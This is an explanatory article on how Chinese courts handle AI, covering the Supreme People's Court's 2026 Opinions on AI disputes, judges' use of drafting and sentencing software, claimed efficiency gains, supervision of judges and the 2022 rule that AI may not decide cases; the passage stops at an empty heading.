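# AI in Chinese courts: judges' tools, court filings and evidence under the September 2026 rules

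## The September 2026 rules and their legal force

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, issued its first nationwide guidance on disputes that involve artificial intelligence, the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (the 2026 Opinions). It has 24 articles and took effect the same day. Most of the articles concern liability for harms such as a deepfake, a chatbot's invention of a criminal charge, or a crash in a car with driver assistance. A smaller group concerns the lawsuit itself: how a court establishes facts when AI is part of the dispute, what duties a party has to the court when AI helped write a filing, and what happens when someone uses AI to deceive a judge. The judges' own use of AI falls under an older SPC text, the *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial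 Intelligence* (2022), or the 2022 Opinions.

China has no general AI statute, so the SPC based the 2026 Opinions on existing laws. The preamble lists eight, including the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Procedure Law. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, described the method in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) as a kind of translation, in which courts apply familiar legal institutions in new settings instead of building a separate system of rules.

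### The court and the document

The Supreme People's Court (SPC) stands at the top of a four-level court system. *How the SPC Supports the Development of Foreign-Related Rule of Law* (2024) lists policy-making, "law-making" and coordination with central Party and state institutions among its functions, alongside hearing cases. In 2025 the SPC took in 29,154 cases, while courts across the country took in about 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases, according to its annual report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). Because fewer than one case in a thousand comes before the SPC, it cannot keep the lower courts consistent by deciding appeals, so it issues written guidance.

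The 2026 Opinions have five parts, which the SPC set out in its press release, the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

| Part | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | Political guidance and three principles: people first, support for innovation, a floor of safety |
| 2 | 3–11 | Civil wrongs: fault, deepfakes, privacy, personal data in model training, chatbot providers, injunctions, consumers, products and vehicles |
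| 3 | 12–16 | Intellectual property: infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts, use of data |
| 4 | 17–20 | Procedure, evidence, misuse of AI in litigation, crimes |
| 5 | 21–24 | Preventing and settling disputes, research, case guidance and supervision, cooperation with other bodies |

Articles 17 to 20 most directly affect how a case proceeds. Under Article 17, a court must explain to the parties what they need to prove and guide them to produce their evidence fully and on time. If the dispute depends on technical questions about AI, the court must also use specialists and lay people. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) lists people's assessors (lay members of the bench), appraisers who carry out formal expert examinations, experts who assist a party, and technical investigators who assist the court. Article 20 covers crimes that people commit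 with the help of AI. One example is a driver who switches on driver assistance, uses a privately fitted device to defeat the car's monitoring, and causes an accident.

The rest of Part 4 covers the examination of evidence and the conduct of litigants. Anyone who files AI-generated material must truthfully disclose that and make sure the content is accurate, and courts can take coercive measures against people who use AI to forge evidence or bring sham lawsuits, as People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reported. Serious cases can lead to prosecution.

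### How a Chinese civil court takes evidence

All of this presupposes ordinary civil procedure. Under the Civil Procedure Law, whoever makes a claim must generally supply the evidence for it. A woman who sues a company because its chatbot defamed her has to prove the output, the harm and, in most cases, the company's fault. The company has to prove the facts it relies on in defence, for instance that it blocked the output as soon as she complained. The statute recognises eight categories of evidence, including documents, witness testimony, appraisal opinions and electronic data (digital files, messages and logs). Each side submits its evidence within a time limit, and the other side may then challenge its authenticity (whether it is genuine and unaltered), its legality (whether the party obtained it lawfully and in the form the law requires) or its relevance (whether it bears on a fact the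 court has to decide). A judge may not base a finding on evidence that the parties have had no chance to challenge. The party with the burden of proof must generally show that its version is highly likely, and it loses the point if the matter is still unclear at the end.

China has no equivalent of American discovery, in which each side can demand the other's internal records. A party who needs a document from the opponent's files usually has to ask the court either to collect it or to order the opponent to produce it. In a dispute over an AI system, the company that runs it often holds the useful records, so the outcome can depend on which side bears the burden of proof.

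Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions mostly keeps the existing burden of proof. Unless a statute expressly provides for liability without fault, or presumes fault, the court applies the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which requires the injured person to prove fault. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, presumes fault, so a company whose handling of personal data causes harm has to show that it was not at fault.

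### What a judge can do with the Opinions

The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes. Although the SPC cannot pass statutes itself, it can interpret them on questions that arise when courts apply them. It does this formally by issuing judicial interpretations, which bind the courts and which judges cite as a basis for their rulings. The SPC must file each one with the Standing Committee. Susan Finder, a legal scholar who follows the SPC closely, wrote in *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law*, on her blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, that the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission reviews these interpretations and may require changes. She added that it is unclear how far they bind anyone outside the court system.

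"Opinions" are generally judicial policy documents, which carry less legal force than judicial interpretations. The difference shows in the reference number. Judicial interpretations carry the prefix 法释 (*fashi*, roughly "law, interpretation"), while the 2026 Opinions are numbered 法发〔2026〕10号, with the prefix 法发 (*fafa*) that the SPC puts on many of its other documents. According to People's Court Daily, a member of the SPC's adjudication committee called the text a "normative document" during the review.

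This matters in practice because a Chinese civil judgment refers to authority in two places, and different rules apply to each. In the reasoning, which opens with "this court holds", the judge explains why the law leads to a given result. The judge then lists the provisions on which the ruling rests. Under rules that the SPC issued in 2009, a civil judgment cites statutes, the legislature's interpretations, judicial interpretations and certain kinds of applicable regulations as its legal basis. Other normative documents can support the reasoning if the judge has found them lawful and valid. In its 2018 guidance on writing judgments, the SPC also allows judges to argue from its own documents on adjudication that are not judicial interpretations. When the SPC published the minutes of a national conference on civil and commercial trials in 2019, it likewise said that judges could reason from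 the minutes but could not cite them as the basis of a ruling.

A court deciding whether an AI developer was at fault would cite Article 1165 of the Civil Code as the legal basis for its decision. In its reasoning, it could consider the factors in Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions, such as how autonomous the system was, how transparent the technology was, and what the developer did and could technically have done to prevent the harm. A judgment that rested on Article 3 alone would lack a proper legal basis. A judge who reached a different result through a sound reading of the Civil Code would not commit a legal error merely by departing from the Opinions, though the appeal court could also consult them.

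The statutes also continue to apply where the Opinions have no provision. Article 7 makes the provider of a generative AI service liable if it fails to act in time after a victim notifies it of infringing output. A provider that has received no notice may still be liable under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an internet service provider jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing somebody's rights and did nothing. The adjudication committee said that courts may apply this rule to AI companies in suitable cases. The SPC wrote no separate provision on the point, but members of the drafting group addressed it in an article on "understanding and application", a type of commentary that SPC drafters publish to accompany new documents.

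The Opinions cannot create an offence or a penalty, so a fine for forging evidence with AI must be based on the Civil Procedure Law, and a prison sentence on the Criminal Law. Finder writes in a post on the Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026) that Article 20 creates no new crime and refers to situations in which existing legislation already permits punishment.

Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, is fairly optimistic that a document of this rank can produce uniformity. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, Fang (2026) wrote that the Opinions give courts a yardstick that goes far beyond guidance through individual cases. But he also thinks that the standard for finding fault, and the limits of the exemptions for open-source and closed models, need to become more workable. His criticism of the fault standard seems right, because Article 3 lists factors without ranking them, and two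 judges could follow it faithfully and still disagree about the same developer. The Opinions do at least give judges and lawyers the same list to argue from.

### Why the SPC chose this form, and how it drafted the text

Chinese courts had begun to need common guidance on AI disputes. Zhao noted in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they had sometimes differed on who is liable for harm by AI. In one well-known case on "hallucination", the tendency of generative AI to present false content as fact, the court found the provider not liable. In another, where the system had made up a criminal charge, the court held the provider responsible. Different facts may explain some of this, but companies and victims could still hardly predict how a court would decide the next case.

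A judicial interpretation would have carried more weight. According to Finder, the SPC chose a different form because it intends interpretations to last for an extended period and drafting them is often slow. She infers this from the SPC's general practice, which she has described in earlier work, not from a published statement about the AI document. Her explanation fits the SPC's press release, in which the court said it had left certain questions unanswered because agreement was hard to reach, and would settle them once it had more experience. The court can easily replace a document of this kind, which suits a text with deliberate gaps in a field that changes every few months.

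The SPC formed a drafting group in 2025. The court's Research Office led the work because the subject went beyond intellectual property, and the Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property, made a major contribution. The drafters first read policy papers, Chinese legislation, foreign laws and court practice, and the questions about AI that Chinese judges had sent in most often. They then consulted local courts, industry representatives, scholars and government departments.

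The SPC did not consult the general public, which Finder points out is normal for policy documents. Judicial interpretations can be drafted more openly. The SPC published a 90-article draft interpretation of the Company Law on 30 September 2025 and accepted comments until 20 October, as the Supreme People's Court Monitor (2025) recorded. The public did at least know that an AI document was coming. Li Jian, who heads the Third Civil Division, spoke about the drafting in March 2026, as MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reported, and SPC officials announced the document again at a press conference on 20 April.

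The sharpest argument during drafting was about innovation. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that many people feared new rules would hold back technology and industry. He thinks the ordinary fault rule partly addresses this fear, because a developer who has done nothing wrong does not have to pay.

The draft then went to the SPC's adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body on judicial matters, which reviewed it line by line and had the drafters make several changes. People's Court Daily described three of them in some detail. The drafters added protection for the dead to Article 4, after debate about AI "resurrections" of deceased people. They added Article 20 because the committee wanted a clearer stance on crime. They also strengthened Article 17 by requiring courts to guide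 the parties and draw on technical help, which had been optional. In addition, they consolidated the provisions on examining evidence. Much of the procedural section was therefore settled only at this last stage of review.

Finder marks parts of her account of the process as surmise. She infers who led the drafting group from the officials at the September press conference and the names on the explanatory article. She thinks the SPC likely consulted the Central Propaganda Department, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the industry ministry, the market regulator and the intellectual property office, because it sits with them on a joint conference whose yearly plans mention rules for AI. She also surmises that it sought the views of the Legislative Affairs Commission. These guesses are plausible and rest on how the institutions normally work together. She has less evidence for her suggestion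 that the SPC chose 7 September to coordinate with Xi Jinping's official visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda. She notes that none of the official commentary said so.

### The questions left open and the route for later guidance

The SPC did not decide whether AI-generated content can enjoy copyright or whether training a model on protected works can be fair use. The drafters told the adjudication committee that they could not yet see these questions clearly enough to settle them, and the committee approved of leaving them out. At the launch, Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the SPC, acknowledged more broadly that the document could not cover every type of AI case and that many problems needed further exploration in practice (Liu, 2026, *涉AI换脸拟声、“AI幻觉”侵权等，最高法发布首个人工智能纠纷案件裁判规则*).

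In the meantime, the SPC plans to guide lower courts through two channels. The People's Court Case Database, which the SPC opened to the public in February 2024, holds cases it has reviewed and selected. Judges must search it when they hear a case. They may use the reasoning of a similar reference case but may not cite that case as the legal basis of a ruling. The Court Answers Platform, which dates from 2023, is an internal system where judges put questions of law to other judges, often in higher courts, and receive written answers. The answers are for reference and are not binding, and the SPC publishes a selection of them. The 2026 Opinions already draw on both channels. The drafters searched the platform for frequent questions about AI and the database for rules that courts had applied.

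Article 22 calls for full use of the database in guiding courts on AI. Part 5 also provides for higher courts to take over cases from lower ones when the cases involve major interests, could establish a rule, or require a common standard across courts. A higher court could therefore try a dispute over AI evidence that began in a district court, hearing it at first instance, and the judgment could enter the database as a model.

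This approach matches the preferences of Zhang Jun, the SPC's president. In a statement included in the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, he said that interpretations and normative documents take a relatively long time to write, and that the court can respond to new problems sooner by publishing cases. Lower courts also publish their own collections. The Beijing Internet Court released eight "typical cases" on AI in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, these cases guide other courts but are not binding precedents, and they may have limited authority unless the SPC itself has designated them as typical.

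The SPC has said it will lay down clear rules on the two copyright questions "in an appropriate manner" once conditions are ripe. It has not said when, or whether the rules would be another set of opinions or a judicial interpretation that judges could cite.

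## How Chinese courts came to use AI

Chinese courts were using software to help decide cases long before the SPC wrote guidance on AI disputes. In 2006 the Zichuan District People's Court in Shandong Province introduced a sentencing program it had developed with a technology company. This is the earliest example in *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Such projects stayed local for about a decade. In 2016 the State Council, China's central government, called for "intelligent courts" in its guidelines on digitisation, and the SPC issued an opinion in 2017 on building them faster.

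The smart court programme that grew out of this puts filing, hearings, case management and decision support on digital systems. The term "smart court" is hard to define because courts have bought or built such different technology. According to The China Story's *Smart Courts*, the clearest official definition is in the government's 2017 AI development plan. It describes a data platform that integrates trials, personnel, data applications, judicial disclosure and "dynamic monitoring", and that promotes the use of AI in work such as collecting evidence.

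### From scanned files to sentencing alerts

The courts began by digitizing case files, because software needs text to work on. A party can now file a case through a website or mobile app, exchange documents with the court and follow the case online. Court staff scan what still arrives on paper, and nearly every later tool works from the resulting electronic file. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said in an interview for 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) that paperless working is still immature in some central and western cities. Courts there also tend to have lighter caseloads, so they have less reason to hurry.

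The internet courts run lawsuits online from filing to judgment, on a shared platform with hearings by video. Hangzhou opened the first in August 2017, and Beijing and Guangzhou followed in September 2018. These courts hear disputes that arise on the internet, such as those over online purchases or copyright. Most of the evidence in such disputes is already electronic, so these courts were convenient places to test new methods, including storing evidence on a blockchain. Under the SPC's 2021 online litigation rules, courts across the country can hold proceedings online if the parties agree.

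Clerks used to type the record of a hearing while people spoke. With speech recognition, software transcribes the hearing as it happens and the clerk corrects the text. Some courts have since held trials without a clerk.

Courts use similar-case search to make rulings more consistent, since two courts can easily treat the same facts differently without knowing it. A system called Faxin Zhitui, which the High People's Court of Inner Mongolia uses, extracts a summary and the basic facts from the current case and compares them with more than 120 million judgments. The judge receives a report of similar cases, relevant legal provisions, and other suits involving the same parties. A branch of Xinjiang's high court has put its own search tool into a word-processor plug-in so judges can look up cases while they write.

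A court that can find similar cases automatically can also measure how far a judge departs from them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a platform, built by the Jiangsu High People's Court, that does this for criminal sentences. The software takes in the case file, predicts a sentence, and compares it with the one the judge proposes. If the gap, expressed as a ratio, exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. For example, if the software predicts two months' detention for a drunk driver and the judge drafts four, the gap is as large as the prediction itself, and a warning would be likely. The judge may have had a good reason for the longer sentence, such as a fact the software missed, but would still have the difference to explain.

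### Evidence checks in Shanghai and drafting in Hainan

Shanghai extended automated checking back to the police investigation. Its "206" system is named after 6 February 2017, the day the central authorities gave the city the task. The Shanghai High People's Court developed it with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlytek staff on the legal standards to build into the code.

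The software checks the criminal case file for each item of evidence that the charge requires, extracts the circumstances that affect the sentence, and compares them with past cases. It then identifies legal issues, points to the applicable law and recommends a sentence. By September 2025 the system was in its fourth version, and iFlytek had designed similar ones for courts and other judicial bodies in provinces including Anhui, Guizhou and Henan. According to the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), the system now assists judges and prosecutors from pre-trial detention to sentencing, and the next step is expected to be its use in every Shanghai criminal case.

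A Shanghai police officer claimed in 2019 that the software made it impossible for police to omit evidence or create false evidence. An automatic checklist can plausibly catch a missing autopsy report, but it is much less able to catch a false confession, because a false confession in the file still meets the checklist's requirement.

The Hainan High People's Court uses an AI system to extract key facts from a case and help write the judgment, drawing on earlier rulings to standardise sentencing and legal reasoning. The system combines language processing and deep learning with knowledge graphs, structured maps of how facts, charges and legal rules connect. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice listed it among those in use in September 2025 but gave no launch date, though the system's components are typical of the years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

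### Drafting with large language models

Older drafting tools worked best when a document followed a fixed pattern. Large language models, which are trained on huge collections of writing and generate text word by word, can produce connected legal reasoning for a case that fits no template. The SPC was already pressing for wider use of AI when these models arrived. In the 2022 Opinions, it aimed for every court to have AI support by the end of 2025.

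The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court started its project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company. It assigned eleven judges to the work full-time, and Liu compares their role to that of product managers in a technology firm. The system went live on 28 June 2024 for civil and commercial cases, and the court later extended it to criminal and administrative cases.

In a civil case, a judge uses the system roughly as follows. The system takes in the complaint, the defence and the evidence, summarises the facts, and identifies the points in dispute. It then suggests questions for the hearing, which the court considers especially useful for less experienced judges. After forming a preliminary view of the outcome, the judge asks the model to draft the reasoning section of the judgment, then revises the draft. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, expect judges to keep working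 in this order however good the models become, because judges remain answerable for the result.

The developers started from a general Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, judicial interpretations, published judgments, legal scholarship and answers from the courts' internal question platform. At launch, the training data totalled about two trillion Chinese characters, and the model was about the size of GPT-3.5. To reduce invented content, the system retrieves text from authoritative legal databases before it writes. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice instead reports that Shenzhen built on the SPC's own model. Both accounts could be true of different versions, since the court has replaced and added base models over time.

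In 2026 Shenzhen added AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry out its steps with some independence. A judge can ask a question about a case, and the agent works out how to search the file for an answer. In May the court and three academic partners issued a guide to agents, *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026), which suggests uses such as serving documents in bulk, entering data and handling simple queries. It also warns that poorly controlled agents could hollow out core judicial powers. Liu, one of the guide's two named drafters, knows the Shenzhen system unusually well, but he also works with the court, which may have influenced his mostly favourable account of the system.

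By June 2026 the system had assisted in more than 600,000 cases. Shenzhen's courts handle over 700,000 cases a year (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025), so it had probably assisted in fewer than half of their cases since its launch. The SPC has built the system's functions into its national case-handling platform, and 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces were trying them out in September, as 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reported.

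Smaller courts have tried to build models too. The Xiangzhou District People's Court in Zhuhai, also in Guangdong Province, launched its "cloud" trial platform on 29 September 2024. In *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, a study of technology companies in the courts, Zheng Xi (2025) calls the platform's model the first in China that a basic-level court developed and trained. The model works from legal questions and the court's fully electronic case files to produce answers, outlines and draft judgments. Zheng Xi gives no figures for its use in 2025, so the platform shows local ambition more clearly than results. Shanghai's No. 2 Intermediate People's Court, which hears many appeals, has a narrower assistant that analyses the earlier judgment, contracts and pleadings, tidies the hearing record and sets out where the parties disagree.

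The SPC introduced its own model, Faxin, in late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *Legal Professionals See a Case for AI, but It's Not Ironclad* (2025). Its training data comes from four judicial databases and includes almost 160 million decisions on the public website China Judgements Online, according to the University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026). The Oxford survey describes what seems to be the same system but calls it the National Judicial AI Platform. The system follows a user's instructions to compare information in electronic files, pick out key points and generate an outline or other text. In September 2025 it was still uncertain whether every court would get it.

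Fourteen months later, the Supreme People's Court (SPC) was still testing its own large model in some intermediate and basic-level courts, according to *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026), its account of two consultation meetings, published on 20 November. The SPC did not name the model, though Faxin is the obvious candidate. It is drafting a separate set of opinions on AI-assisted adjudication to govern the next tests.

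These trials run through "One Network", the national platform that is meant to replace the separate systems of individual courts. Those systems often could not exchange data, so a litigant with business in two provinces had to use two sets of software. One Network provides a single entry point for filing, mediation, trial and enforcement. It also lets the SPC deliver the same AI tool to distant courts without waiting for each to buy its own.

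### How much time the systems save

The most striking figures come from Hainan, where judgments have reportedly taken over 50% less time to produce and 70% less time to write since the system came in, and procedural documents up to 90% less time to draft. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice repeats these figures without identifying who measured them, in how many cases, or against what baseline. Savings of this size are plausible for routine forms, but a 90% cut to a notice that used to take ten minutes frees only nine minutes, which helps little if the judge spends the day on hearings and disputed facts.

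The national claim, that AI had cut judges' workload by more than a third, is also hard to check. It comes from a July 2022 report by Xu Jianfeng, director of the information centre at the SPC, which runs the programme (Chen, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*).

Between July and September 2024, just after the launch in June, Shenzhen's courts resolved 87,000 civil and commercial cases, 31% more than before. Judges in these fields each resolved an average of 49 cases a month, up from 33 a year earlier, an increase the Chinese Academy of Engineering puts at 48.5%. If both percentages compare the same periods, the number of judges sharing the work must have fallen by about 12%, and some of the rise per judge would reflect a smaller team or a change in who was counted as part of it.

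The court later reported 744 cases per judge for all of 2025, which was 249 (about 50%) more than in 2024 and 261 more than the Guangdong Province average. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (William Zheng, 2026) took these figures from the court's own social media post. They show that output rose after the system arrived, but they do not isolate its effect. A judge can also close more cases because more simple ones come in, colleagues take over other duties, or managers press harder. In 2025, courts nationwide also changed how they handle mediation, which complicates comparisons with 2024.

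The SPC's figures for One Network have a similar problem. In its 2026 work report, the SPC wrote that the share of first-instance civil cases filed online in Hunan rose by 15 percentage points after the trial began. It also wrote that the eight areas with more than six months on the platform had better rates of appeal and of petitions for retrial than the national average. The Hunan figure at least compares the same courts before and after. The SPC gave no earlier rates for the eight areas, which may already have been better than average before they joined the platform.

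In a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, Lou (2025) studied speech transcription and the later move to trials without a clerk. Lou used judgments, recordings of livestreamed trials and internal records of when the technology arrived. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in courts that adopted a reform with the change over the same period in courts that had not. For example, if the average hearing had become 30 minutes shorter in adopting courts and 10 minutes shorter elsewhere, the estimated effect of the reform would be 20 minutes. Lou found significant gains in efficiency and effectiveness, and no sign that they came from making staff work more. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which may not hold if better-run courts adopted first. The study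 is still firmer evidence than a before-and-after count, but it concerns transcription and does not support the savings claimed for drafting.

Speed could also reduce quality. Liu and Li worry that if a judge decides a case and a model then writes the reasons, a mistaken decision may become harder to correct. Judges sometimes discover that a decision is unsound while writing out the reasons for it, and a fluent argument from the model removes that occasion for doubt. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, so for now this remains a reasonable concern.

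Judges disagree about how useful the tools are. Zheng Xi heard from many grassroots judges that their courts' smart systems were unintelligent and unpleasant to use, and that some colleagues refused to use them. Liu, who interviewed about twenty judges and developers in Shenzhen between July and November 2024, reports that many judges there also resisted at first, but most changed their minds after trying the system. One senior judge in company cases valued its ability to keep track of details in a long file. Others thought it weak on very complex cases, and judges who handle small loans had little interest because their judgments need hardly any reasoning.

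### Relief for judges and supervision of judges

In *Towards Smarter and Fairer Justice?*, Papagianneas reviewed Chinese scholarship on the smart courts and found four main themes: efficiency, consistency, transparency and supervision, and fairness. Much of the argument about motives is over whether the programme is meant mainly to relieve overloaded judges or to watch them more closely.

Chinese courts are overloaded. They concluded 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 8.9% more than in 2024. The SPC's 2026 work report breaks these cases down as follows.

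| Type of case | Concluded in 2025 | Share | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and commercial | 22.31 million | 61.6% | +9.2% |
| Enforcement of judgments | 10.54 million | 29.1% | +15.6% |
| Criminal | 1.56 million | 4.3% | −7.8% |
| Administrative | 0.74 million | 2.0% | +9.2% |
| Other, such as jurisdiction and judicial assistance | 1.06 million | 2.9% | −19.5% |

The totals exclude disputes that mediators settled after the court had registered them but before it took them up for trial. They cannot be compared with older figures, such as the 45.6 million new cases in 2023, and the apparent fall since then does not show that the courts' workload has eased. The SPC excluded settled disputes from both the 2024 and 2025 figures when it calculated growth rates. It still listed "many cases, few people" among the courts' main difficulties.

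The number of judges has not kept up with a caseload that grew by millions. Zhuhao Wang, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told an interviewer that personnel reform had left the courts with a limited number of judges. The reform made judges requalify for a fixed number of posts, and by 2017 it had reduced the number of judges from about 210,000 to 120,000. More recent measures have been small relative to the growth in cases. In 2025 the SPC and other bodies moved 1,353 posts to the busiest grassroots courts, and the courts had more than 3,700 retired judges working as mediators.

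Litigants may benefit too. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* reports that Li and Chen surveyed roughly 1,000 internet users and interviewed over 100 people seeking legal aid. They concluded that technology was helping courts with backlogs and giving parties cheaper options. But overload does not explain every choice of tool. Loan contracts were the largest group of first-instance civil cases in 2025, at 4.79 million, yet Shenzhen's judges found AI-written reasoning least useful in small-loan cases. A court that wanted only to clear its backlog would gain more from bulk filing, standard forms and automatic service of documents.

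The Shanghai courts' own documents provide evidence of the supervisory purpose. In a tender for a case-handling system, the courts explain that their "digital court" project began in 2023 with the supervision of trials, using small programs to flag flaws in cases, and that the next phase will extend it to helping judges. A companion tender calls for a supervision system that monitors cases from filing until after judgment, looking for defects in quality, irregular procedure and hidden risks to judicial integrity. Shenzhen, by contrast, started with judges' drafting work.

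The SPC has the same aim nationally. It describes One Network as a way to move from supervision after the event to warnings and prevention while a case is under way. Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, identify the platform as an initiative of the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, and link it to supervision of every case from start to finish. Zhang also favours having court presidents and division heads review their judges' work. They reviewed 14.16 million cases in 2025, almost two-fifths of all concluded cases. Managers could not read that many files closely, so software that picks out the unusual ones is appealing.

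In many courts, the software automatically sends court leaders a deviation warning when a judge's decision differs greatly from its prediction, according to Zheng Xi, who cites a 2017 account of the courts in Suzhou. He argues that this will pressure judges to follow the prediction, and that the software's scientific appearance adds to the pressure. This seems likely even if no one orders a judge to change a sentence, because a judge who departs from the prediction may have to discuss it with the person who assesses their performance.

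Some scholars outside China draw political conclusions. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues warn that enthusiasm for government by algorithm could be connected to attacks on judicial authority. Benjamin Chen, who co-wrote the survey of litigants, told the University of Hong Kong's magazine that AI in the courts also serves the needs of the Communist Party (*The Appeal of Machine Justice*, HKU Bulletin, 2021). Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that words such as "transparency" and "fairness" mean very different things in Chinese and common-law courts. A foreign reader may take transparency to mean that the public can see what judges do, while a Chinese official may mainly mean that judges' superiors can see it.

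There are good reasons to supervise judges. In 2025, disciplinary bodies dealt with 995 local court staff for abusing their power over trials or enforcement, and an alert could help a litigant whose judge has taken a bribe. But a sentence can depart from the average because the judge was corrupt, was careless, or noticed what was different about the case, and the ratio in a system like Jiangsu's doesn't distinguish between these causes.

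It is therefore hard to tell from the technology alone whether a tool serves to lighten judges' work or to supervise them. A list of similar cases saves a judge an afternoon of research, but it also gives a division head a standard for checking the result. Commercial interest and prestige have also encouraged the spread of AI in courts. iFlytek earned 728 million yuan in 2023 from its business with courts and other law-and-order bodies, and local courts like to announce a national or world first. The SPC seems to have noticed these pressures. Participants at its November 2026 meetings agreed that courts must never pursue efficiency one-sidedly, or push AI forward blindly to attract attention or be first. They also wanted judges to remain responsible for deciding cases, and court presidents and division heads to remain responsible for supervising them.

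## What a judge may leave to an AI tool

The 2026 Opinions appear to contain no rule on judges' own use of AI, based on the summary of all 24 articles that the Supreme People's Court published with them. Article 17 requires courts to get help with technical questions, but People's Court Daily lists only people as sources of that help. Judges therefore still work under the 2022 Opinions, which China Justice Observer, an English-language portal on Chinese law, classes as judicial policy and marks as valid.

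The SPC said in its account of the November 2026 consultation that the opinions it is drafting on AI-assisted adjudication would fill specific gaps in the existing rules.

### What the 2022 Opinions permit

The 2022 Opinions have 20 articles and the reference number 法发〔2022〕33号, which puts them in the same class as the 2026 Opinions. The SPC issued them on 8 December 2022, just over a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They mention large language models only once, in Article 16, as a subject for research. Judges who now draft with such models are following rules written mostly with older software in mind.

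Under Article 2, the courts were to have a largely complete system of AI applications by 2025 that noticeably lightened judges' routine work. By 2030 the system should give high-level support at every stage of a case, cut routine work by a large margin, and follow norms that society generally accepts. Article 2 doesn't say how many courts the 2025 target covers, though the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice summarises it as AI in every court. The target is loose enough that it is hard to say whether the SPC met it. The routine work in both targets is 事务性工作, meaning administrative tasks such as sorting files and serving documents, and does not include deciding cases.

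Articles 3 to 7 set out five principles. Article 3, on safety and legality, bans unlawful AI products and protects state secrets and personal data. Under Article 4, on fairness, skewed data or a biased model must not affect the course or result of a trial. Article 5 contains the auxiliary principle. Article 6, on transparency, requires that the responsible bodies be able to examine and test a system, from how it collects data to the logic behind its suggestions. Article 7 requires tools to respect public order and "core socialist values", and calls for procedures to deal with ethical risks. Article 20 adds ethics committees, compliance reviews and safety assessments to control risk.

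The SPC then lists the uses it supports.

| Article | Field | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Handling cases | Guiding and reviewing evidence, suggesting laws and similar cases, helping with rulings in every type of case, drafting and checking documents |
| 9 | Routine work | Sorting electronic files, separating simple cases from complex ones, suggesting where and how to serve documents, producing hearing records |
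| 10 | Managing the court | Warning that a ruling departs from similar ones, looking for irregular conduct and corruption risks |
| 11 | Serving the public | Answering questions about lawsuits and mediation, estimating how a lawsuit may end |
| 12 | New uses | Exploring further applications as the technology develops |

This list is generous, and Article 12 leaves it open-ended. There is no matching list of forbidden uses, so a court has to use the principles, above all Article 5, to decide whether a new tool goes too far.

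### The wording of the auxiliary principle

Article 5 covers four practical questions.

| Question | Key words in Chinese | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | 人工智能都不得代替法官裁判 | AI may not rule in a judge's place, whatever level the technology reaches |
| What status does an AI result have? | 仅可作为……参考 | It may serve only as a reference, either for deciding cases or for supervising and managing trials |
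| May a user refuse the tool? | 有权选择是否利用 | Users of every kind may choose whether to use AI assistance, and may stop at any time |
| Who answers for the judgment? | 司法责任最终由裁判者承担 | Judicial responsibility ultimately rests with whoever made the ruling |

The phrase about the level of technology is easy to miss in the official English version, which has "disregarding technology advancement". The Chinese version makes clear that the ban does not depend on AI being worse at the job than judges. Arguments based on AI's weakness become less convincing as the technology improves. In 2025, Zheng Xi argued for keeping AI away from fact-finding partly because of a scientific consensus that the technology was still at a low level of intelligence, and models have improved a great deal since then. That progress weakens his other argument less, because it rests on China's three procedure laws, which give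 the power to try cases to the courts alone, however capable a machine becomes.

Article 5 also requires that the body hearing the case (审判组织) always exercise the power to decide. Depending on the case, this body is a single judge, a panel or the court's adjudication committee. A panel of three therefore could not count an AI system's view as a fourth vote or use it to break a disagreement.

The right to refuse AI has limits. Judges and clerks are users, and so is a member of the public who asks a court chatbot for advice. A litigant whose judge drafts with AI is not a user in the ordinary sense, and Article 5 gives that litigant no obvious right to demand a judge who works without it. Judges have the right to refuse, but their workload may make it hard to use. In Shenzhen, a judge who wrote every judgment unaided would struggle to keep up with colleagues who use the system.

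### Guidance since 2025

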